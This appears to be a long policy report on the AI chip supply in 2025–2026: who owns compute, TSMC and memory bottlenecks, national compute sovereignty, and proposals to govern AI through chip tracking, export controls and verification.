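A seller with this much choice of customers could also penalise those who used rival chips. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that American competition officials were looking into whether Nvidia did so. Nvidia replied that it won business on merit.

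Google has gone furthest in avoiding Nvidia. Its own chips, called TPUs, supply most of its computing power, which equalled about 5 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A hyperscaler that designs its own chip avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin and waiting for Nvidia's supply, but it still competes with Nvidia for capacity at the same factories.

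### TSMC's caution limits everyone else

In January 2026 C.C. Wei of TSMC said cloud companies had told him that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck and that they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier. In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, the critic Ed Zitron (2026) argues instead that many of the chips companies have bought are not yet installed. Both could be right, since a company may be short of the newest chips and still need months to get its last delivery running.

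TSMC could not fix the shortage quickly, because its cautious spending in 2023 and 2024 had limited what it could make in 2026. At the time, it planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026, but Wei expected this to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. Until new fabs opened in 2028 and 2029, TSMC would mostly try to get more output from its existing fabs. In the meantime, a hyperscaler that doubled its budget could outbid other buyers for chips but could not increase the total supply to match.

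Stratechery argues that TSMC will take more risk only if it fears losing customers to Samsung or Intel. But the first big customer to switch would bear the cost and the risk, while its rivals would benefit from the extra capacity anyway, so each has a reason to let another go first.

AI chips are scarce because demand has grown even faster than supply. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

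### Owners and tenants

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies have just over 5% of the world's AI compute, compared with 71% for the five largest hyperscalers. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. The table shows how much compute the leading American developers used in December 2025, based on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). One H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

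| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | Likely range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
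| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own data centres |

Together these developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest runs other services, such as systems that choose advertisements and recommend videos.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10–15% of the compute in operation. OpenAI's computing power had quadrupled in each of the previous two years. If it kept quadrupling each year while the world's supply grew 2.5-fold each year, OpenAI's share would reach 26–38% by the end of 2027. It could not keep up that pace for long, because the larger a developer's share becomes, the more its growth depends on how many chips TSMC can make.

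Some companies rent computing capacity to their competitors. Google DeepMind uses only about a third of Google's compute, and Google rents some of the rest to Anthropic, whose models compete with DeepMind's. Google can allocate new chips to DeepMind, its advertising business or Anthropic. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Few cloud providers can supply a developer that needs a million accelerators, even though the concentration index for cloud services is fairly low. The developer is safe while its contract lasts, but afterwards the provider may raise the price or give the accelerators to its own AI laboratory. The provider also takes a risk, because accelerators lose value quickly and few other customers could rent that many.

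### Three trillion dollars of promises

By October 2026 Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, by Bloomberg's count. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) divides this into about $1.3 trillion of future leases and $1.9 trillion of other orders. Alphabet had committed to more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta to more than $800 billion.

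Some of the leases run for 30 years, and some of the money is for things like entertainment rights and consumer gadgets, so the total is not a budget for AI chips. It still helps explain who gets them, because a company that has signed for buildings and electricity years ahead can take delivery as soon as a supplier has chips to ship.

Developers have also made large spending commitments. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter. Anthropic's revenue is still growing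 fast, so the commitments are less reckless than the 13-year figure suggests, but the company cannot meet them without much more growth.

Adding the $895 billion to the $3 trillion could count the same hardware twice, since Amazon and Google buy chips partly because Anthropic has promised to rent them.

The companies also invest in one another. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, running on Nvidia chips. Cen and colleagues warn that such circular financing may be a sign of market concentration or may inflate companies' values. It can also be a reasonable way for a young company to pay for equipment it could not otherwise afford. Because some of the buyer's money comes from the sellers, demand is harder to judge, and Wei's habit of questioning his customers' customers seems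 sensible.

The spending has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. If AI revenue disappoints, they will probably have other profits to cover the losses, but most neoclouds and developers will not. The hyperscalers might then be able to buy those companies' chips cheaply.

### Dearer phones and computers

The AI boom affects people who never use an AI model, because phones and computers need memory from the same manufacturers. SK hynix cannot make phone memory from a wafer it uses for high-bandwidth memory. Micron said in 2024 that its high-bandwidth memory took about three times as many wafers as ordinary memory of the same capacity. At that ratio, a fab that moved 30% of its wafers to high-bandwidth memory would lose 30% of its ordinary output and gain only one gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory for every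 three gigabytes lost.

In December 2026 the market researcher IDC said supply agreements and locked-in AI orders were taking about half the available memory capacity. In a forecast reported in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026 and shipments of phones and PCs to each fall by about 14%, then fall further in 2027. On those figures, buyers would spend about 11% more in total on 14% fewer smartphones (1.29 × 0.86 = 1.11).

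Part of the 29% may come from shops selling fewer cheap phones. If half of all phones sold cost $150 and half cost $600, the average price is $375. If sales of the cheap ones halve, the average rises 20% to $450, although neither phone's price has changed.

The memory shortage harms people on low incomes. IDC expected about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Memory makes up a larger share of the cost of a cheap phone, and the phone's maker has little profit to absorb a price increase. Data-centre companies can absorb higher memory prices more easily.

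### Countries without chip factories

Most governments cannot build a leading-edge fab, but many want AI data centres at home. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, propose three tests of how much control a country has over its AI compute:

- How much AI compute is on the country's territory?
- What nationality are the companies that own the data centres?
- What nationality are the companies that sell the accelerators?

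Nine large public cloud companies had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large connected data centres. Only 132 of these regions had accelerators, and they were in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Nine of those countries had hardware suited to running AI models but not to training them. Only the United States, China and a few European countries had AI data centres run by their own companies.

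The United States had 26 of the AI regions and China 22, but Epoch AI's ownership figures suggest a much wider gap. The regional count gives the same weight to a region with a few hundred accelerators as to one with a hundred thousand, a limit of the method that the OECD acknowledges in *The geography of AI compute*.

The third test is also generous to the United States, because it counts an Nvidia accelerator as American even though TSMC usually makes the processor in Taiwan. No country would pass if the test covered manufacturing.

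### Saudi Arabia and Kenya

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) draws on public reports of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total value. Among projects with reported AI uses, their share of the value was 56%. The researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total value, so the real American share may be higher.

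Saudi Arabia is well placed to host AI data centres because it has money, land and cheap energy. Humain, a state-owned AI company founded in 2025, is building large ones there. Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators running data centres in the country, with the Americans accounting for more of the investment. Their data end in 2024, before Humain existed, so Saudi companies probably own a larger share now.

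Saudi control is weakest over the supply of chips. Humain planned its data centres mainly around American chips, which it needed US permission to import. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips or their equivalent. Saudi Arabia could pay for the building and own everything in it, but the US government still decided how many accelerators it could install.

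Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, has data centres, but Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu found that the nine cloud companies had accelerators in only one African country, South Africa. A data centre without accelerators can store medical records or run a tax website, but it is little use for training a large model. Smaller local providers, which the researchers did not count, may have accelerators.

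In May 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion plan for Kenya that included a data centre running on geothermal power. The data centre would give Kenya computing capacity on its own territory, but leave it dependent on foreign owners and foreign chips. Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators in Kenya too, and the Americans again had the larger share by value. Having both may give the government some choice, but much less bargaining power than Saudi Arabia has, because Kenya contributes little capital of its own.

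A Kenyan company can rent accelerators in another country, and for many uses that is cheaper and good enough. But few companies in poorer countries seem to do this on a large scale. The World Bank estimates that lower-middle-income countries bought 2% of American cloud exports in 2023 and that low-income countries bought almost none. Renting abroad also exposes users to foreign licensing rules on remote access.

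Vili Lehdonvirta has compared countries that control AI compute to oil producers. The comparison fits chipmakers better than countries that only host the chips. An oil state owns its oil, while a country with a foreign-owned data centre may get some tax revenue and jobs but have little say over who uses the machines. The host country also has to supply the electricity, water and land. A local data centre makes most sense for work that the government needs to keep running, or keep under its own law, during a dispute with another country.

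### Can a country buy independence?

Cloud and chip companies now sell worried governments "sovereign" services, which can keep data inside the country or let local staff run the system. Stanford University researchers reviewed the products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Stanford HAI reports that these products increase domestic control over infrastructure and data. The products can also tie customers more closely to the seller. A government that builds everything around Nvidia's chips and software would find it expensive to switch, according to CIO Dive's account of the study.

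The European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act goes further, setting four levels of sovereignty and aiming to keep non-European companies from running cloud infrastructure for sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press. Critics at the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, argue in *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026) that Europe would be withdrawing from the only computing supply chain able to support the most advanced AI. They would rather Europe sped up building permits and expanded its power grid.

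A European-owned operator with accelerators already installed could keep running them after a foreign government ordered its own companies to stop serving European customers, although, as critics point out, it would still need Nvidia's chips. The ownership rule makes sense for a hospital network or a defence ministry, but much less for an ordinary business that just wants the best price.

Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence," in which countries identify what they depend on, use several suppliers and make it easy to move work between them. This is more realistic than self-sufficiency for nearly every country. It works best for cloud services and software, which have several suppliers, and less well for advanced processors.

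### Public and shared compute

Governments can also buy accelerators and share them among researchers, small companies and public bodies. The case for doing so is strongest for work with little commercial value, such as independent safety research or models for minority languages, because a public body can allocate chips by criteria other than how much each customer or product earns, which is how hyperscalers allocate theirs.

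A public computer needs rules because time used by one team is unavailable to others. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) applies the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share fisheries and irrigation water without exhausting them. The groups that succeeded usually knew who was entitled to use the resource, monitored its use and let members help change the rules. For a shared computer, that might mean publishing who gets time on it and giving users a vote on how to divide that time.

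Researchers have already used public compute to train useful models. In 2022 BigScience, an international research group, trained the openly licensed language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. EuroHPC, a European programme, has since paid for much larger machines, and the United States is piloting a National AI Research Resource.

The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that smaller states should pool enough compute to have a fallback. Without one, a government that regulates a foreign AI company has to worry that the company will leave. A shared machine could help even if it were less powerful than a hyperscaler's, as long as it could keep essential services running.

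These projects buy from the same suppliers as everyone else. JUPITER, EuroHPC's largest AI machine, uses about 24,000 Nvidia accelerators. The American pilot relies partly on computing time donated by Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies, so it also depends on their willingness to keep donating. Governments can buy AMD chips instead, as EuroHPC did for a machine in Finland, but AMD relies on the same leading-edge foundry as Nvidia.

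The difference in scale is just as big a problem. OpenAI used roughly 70 times JUPITER's computing power in December 2025. At about $4.5 million for an installed rack of 72 GPUs, a public cluster with 10,000 GPUs would cost about $625 million, and its owner would have to replace the chips within a few years to keep up. A group of rich countries could afford that, but Kenya would find it very hard and might get more from a guaranteed share of someone else's machine.

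Public buyers can improve their position by ordering together and committing several years ahead, as Nvidia's largest customers do. But until TSMC and the memory makers expand production, most of the accelerators public buyers get would otherwise have gone to someone else.

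## Proposals to govern AI through its chips, 2021 to 2026

The shortage of AI chips hurts public buyers, but the small number of suppliers behind it could help governments regulate AI. In 2021 the policy researchers Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued that governments should measure and monitor AI development themselves instead of relying on what companies told them. Many later proposals would do this through chips. Supporters call this approach compute governance, which means regulating AI by tracking, restricting or allocating the chips it needs.

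### Why regulate chips?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are easier to control than AI's other inputs. Anyone with a copy of a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can share it for almost nothing, but somebody has to make, ship and install every accelerator. The paper cites four properties of chips: governments can detect them, withhold them and count them, and only a few companies make them.

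Large AI projects are hard to hide. A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100s needs about 150 megawatts of electricity and gives off a similar amount of heat, so officials can look for it in power records or infrared images. But they can't tell from power use alone whether its chips are training an AI model or simulating the climate.

Export licences can work for chips because suppliers can refuse to deliver them, but nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

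Officials can also count chips and estimate how much calculation a training run involves:

operations = chips × operations per second × share of top speed achieved × seconds

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If 10,000 of them run at 40% of that speed, they reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and gives its developer extra duties.

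The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that regulating models by their capabilities would be more direct, but that people often discover those capabilities only after training.

Belfield also compares the AI supply chain with the nuclear industry. Each good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Regulators could therefore record nearly all new AI chips by dealing with a few companies.

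### Which tools exist?

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms and used published research to judge how close each was to being used. The table shows some of the main ones.

| Mechanism | What it would do | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Stop sales to certain buyers and countries | In use |
| Cloud companies' records | Show who used how many chips, and for how long | In use, mainly for billing |
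| Inspections | Let officials count the chips in a data centre | Possible now |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Show who is behind a large order | Near-term |
| Chip register | Follow each chip from the fab until its owner scraps it | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal delay | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term; demonstrated on H100s |
| Counters inside chips | Record or limit calculations | Needs research |
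| Proof of training | Let an inspector check how a developer trained a model | Needs research |
| Off-switches | Stop a chip whose licence has expired | Needs research |
| Joint approval | Block a training run until several parties sign | Only proposed |

A chip register would resemble a vehicle register. Each chip would have an identity number, and its owners would report where it was and when they sold it. Belfield proposes adding random audits. If 1% of the chips had gone missing, an inspector who asked to see 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

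Location checks could make some visits unnecessary. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question, and the chip answers using a secret key stored inside it. Since no signal travels faster than light, at about 300,000 kilometres a second, the reply time sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = 300,000 × reply time in seconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China. A slow answer proves much less, because the network may have caused the delay. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

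Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Chips that limit their own use are further from being ready. In one design, thousands of small circuits inside the chip each hold an allowance of calculations, and the chip stops working when the allowance runs out unless a regulator renews it. An owner could attack these circuits physically. Ansari argues that designers cannot make tampering impossible, so they should aim to make it expensive and detectable, as nuclear inspectors do.

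### Cloud companies as enforcers

Many leading AI developers rent their chips, so cloud companies already have much of the information regulators would want. These companies could act like banks, which must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 took this approach, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 gives data-centre operators a narrower reason to check their customers.

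Cloud companies could also use software to guess what customers are doing from their power use and network traffic. In a test that Ansari cites, such software identified AI training with 95% accuracy. Software this accurate would still raise many false alarms if training runs were rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs and the software were right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it would find 95 of the training runs but also flag 495 other jobs. Researchers have not systematically tested such software on customers who try to disguise their work.

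A developer could also split a training run between several cloud companies, as money launderers split large deposits. The open model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, and Ansari notes that someone could in theory disguise such a run as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. The companies would struggle to notice this unless they shared their records.

Hyperscalers also have a conflict of interest. Google rents chips to Anthropic, competes with it and trains models on its own hardware. If Google enforced the rules, it would report on both a rival and itself, so regulators would need a way to check its reports.

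### Verifying an international agreement

Scher and Thiergart examined how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Scher and Thiergart preferred tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips and a developer might spread one training run across many smaller sites.

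Inspectors would also have to account for what the chips were doing. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can explain 6.7 million of these, 500,000 are left. That is too few for the 10²⁵-operation training run described earlier, which needs about 6.9 million chip-hours, but the run could have been split across 14 data centres with the same gap.

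Inspectors could check the owner's account by repeating some of the work in a data centre that both countries trusted, but it would be difficult to set up one secure enough to protect each side's secrets. A simpler option would be to limit the connections between chips. For example, chips could be arranged in groups of 128, with fast links within each group but very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's answers but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, although inspectors would still need access to the building.

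Belfield proposes using access to chips to persuade countries to accept inspections. Only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. This would give governments a good reason to join, as long as they could not buy similar chips from a seller outside the agreement.

### The American bill on chip location

The United States may soon require exporters to track their chips, mainly to stop smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for about 220 clusters the size of the one on which DeepSeek said it trained V3, which had 2,048 chips.

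Early versions of the bill set a much shorter deadline. The *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks. That July, the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (House Rules Committee, 2025) also allowed on-site audits, company certifications or other methods. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gave the department a year, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise visits. The concern is reasonable because an owner who knew when inspectors were coming could hide evidence.

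In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster had nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia already has a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could indicate which country a customer's chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

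Opponents also worry about hacking. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would make chips less secure. In the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, supporters reply that the bill does not require a kill switch or any feature that disables a chip outside an approved area. That answers part of the objection, but it means officials could locate a smuggled chip without being able to disable it.

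The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text includes new requirements for companies to track their chips. The House could vote on the bill that week. The March version of the tracking rules applied to chips that companies exported or transferred abroad. Such rules would help enforce export controls, but they would not create a register of the many AI chips in American data centres.

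### Should chipmaking stay concentrated?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should preserve their ability to restrain AI, even if they do not want to restrain it yet. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. If governments decided to act, they would ban training runs above a certain size, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade.

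To keep this possible, Barnett wants governments to track existing chips and keep chip production concentrated. At a minimum, they would allow chipmaking machines to go only to countries likely to accept inspections later. Keeping production concentrated conflicts with reshoring policies, which spread it out so that a war or disaster in one place cannot stop supply. China's efforts to replace foreign chips spread production further.

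The effect of new plants on inspectors depends on which sites inspectors must watch. Every leading accelerator needs a processor, memory and packaging, so inspectors who only want to count new accelerators can watch whichever step has the fewest sites. If the world had 20 suitable processor fabs, 18 memory fabs and 5 packaging plants, for example, they could watch just the 5 packaging plants. If reshoring added 7 more packaging plants, they would have to watch 12, still fewer than the fabs of either kind. If China then built a separate supply chain with 4 packaging plants and at least 4 fabs of each kind, they would have to watch 16 packaging plants.

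These numbers are invented, but the real number of factories is also fairly small. According to a count Ansari cites, fewer than two dozen fabs made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 1,000 nuclear sites.

Inspectors could therefore manage sixteen plants if they could enter them all. Reshoring adds plants mostly in countries that already cooperate on export controls, and many of the new plants belong to TSMC, which could keep the same records at each one. Chinese plants are a bigger problem because inspectors would need Beijing's permission. If China stayed outside an agreement, it could also sell chips to countries that other suppliers had refused.

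Chips are much harder to monitor once they are in use. Google owns about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, equal to about 5 million H100s, so the world total is equal to around 20 million. Inspectors would have 200 sites to visit if each data centre held the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, or 20,000 sites if each held 1,000.

Barnett recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from large cloud companies instead. This would probably help inspectors more than stopping new fabs in Arizona or Japan. But it would hurt countries that want their own data centres so that a foreign company or government cannot cut them off.

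Governments can therefore spread factories between friendly countries without giving up much oversight, as long as each factory reports its output. They have no similar solution to Chinese competition. A game-theoretic study cited by Ansari found that very strict export controls can speed up a rival's innovation, while loose ones are easy to evade. Barnett also wants talks with China, and any lasting worldwide limit would depend on those talks.

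There may not be much time to develop the more advanced tools. Ansari estimates that chipmaking will remain concentrated enough to impose them until between 2032 and 2036. Counters inside chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and about 4 more years to become widespread. Even if work had begun in early 2026, they would not be widespread until between mid-2031 and 2034. Both sets of dates are rough, but the counters could come too late if Ansari's earlier date is right.

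### How long would limits on chips work?

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. For a model that takes 100,000 GPUs to train today, developers would need:

- at 3 times a year, about 11,000 GPUs after two years;
- at 60 times a year, about 28 GPUs after two years.

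If inspectors watched only clusters of more than 1,000 GPUs, developers could train the same model outside their view after just over four years at the slower rate, or just over one year at the faster rate, assuming the chips and training time stay the same.

Developers have other ways round a limit. They could train a large model legally in one country and use its answers to train a smaller one elsewhere. They could also have a model do more of its calculation when it answers questions and less during training. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the best ones.

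Even so, developers with the most computing power will usually reach new abilities first. Governments could get some warning before those abilities spread by watching the largest clusters. They could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but they would then have to monitor more universities, companies and eventually individuals.

Barnett would slow this process by restricting research into more efficient general-purpose AI, perhaps with regular interviews of researchers. That would be far more intrusive than a chip register, and harder to justify to people who doubt the danger is severe. Without such restrictions, limits on chips would probably only delay the danger. They would also do little once someone released a dangerous model, because a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train a model that others can run on a few.

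### Who would make the rules?

Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance could concentrate power and expose private information. They suggest leaving small computers out of the rules, using methods that protect privacy, reviewing the controls regularly and giving people legal protections against misuse. These safeguards would help researchers and small businesses, but they would not give other countries a say in what the United States allowed them to buy.

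Off-switches would worsen this imbalance. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist a system that lets a few chip-producing states disable their data centres. One proposal would require several governments to approve certain uses of the chips, so that no country could decide alone. Nobody has worked out in detail which governments would vote or what would happen if they disagreed.

Barnett's advice on cloud services has a similar problem. It would send more customers to the large companies that already own most AI compute. Barnett also expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, and some of them are these same cloud companies. A policy meant to make AI easier to control could therefore strengthen some of the companies that governments would have to confront.

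Garrido-Merchán takes from Elinor Ostrom the standard that people affected by rules should be able to help change them. By that standard, countries without chips or factories should have a role in any international agreement. Belfield's proposed AI agency would promote access and shared benefits as well as inspections, which could give these countries a reason to join. They would still have less bargaining power than Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands because they have no essential supplies to withhold.

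Workers have little part in these proposals, but inspectors could need their help. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews would be effective for checking claims, including how many chips a factory makes. A fab technician might notice unrecorded production that cameras missed. Workers would take a serious risk by reporting it, especially migrants who could lose their right to stay in Taiwan. An agreement that relied on workers' reports would need to protect their jobs and visas.

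### Who could stop supply today?

Several governments and companies could interrupt the supply of new AI chips in December 2026. The table shows roughly what each could do alone, assuming companies obeyed government orders.

| Who | What they could stop or delay alone | Where they would need others |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most sales of advanced accelerators outside China, including those made in Taiwan with American technology | Chips made in China |
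| Taiwan, or TSMC itself | Most new leading accelerators | Chips from Samsung, Intel and Chinese fabs |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Micron's memory |
| Netherlands | New EUV machines, and servicing by ASML | Stopping existing fabs quickly |
| China | Its own chips, and much of the supply of gallium and rare earths | Factories with stocks or other suppliers |
| Nvidia | Its own accelerators | Google's chips and other rivals |
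| Memory workers | Some or all of one company's output, in a large strike | The other memory suppliers |
| A large cloud company | Its customers' access to rented chips | Developers with their own data centres |

Either the United States or Taiwan could therefore stop most new supply outside China by itself, though at enormous cost to its own companies. A worldwide stop would also require China to take part. None of these measures would switch off chips that developers already own. To do that, governments would have to order the owners to stop using them, cut off their electricity or seize the machines.
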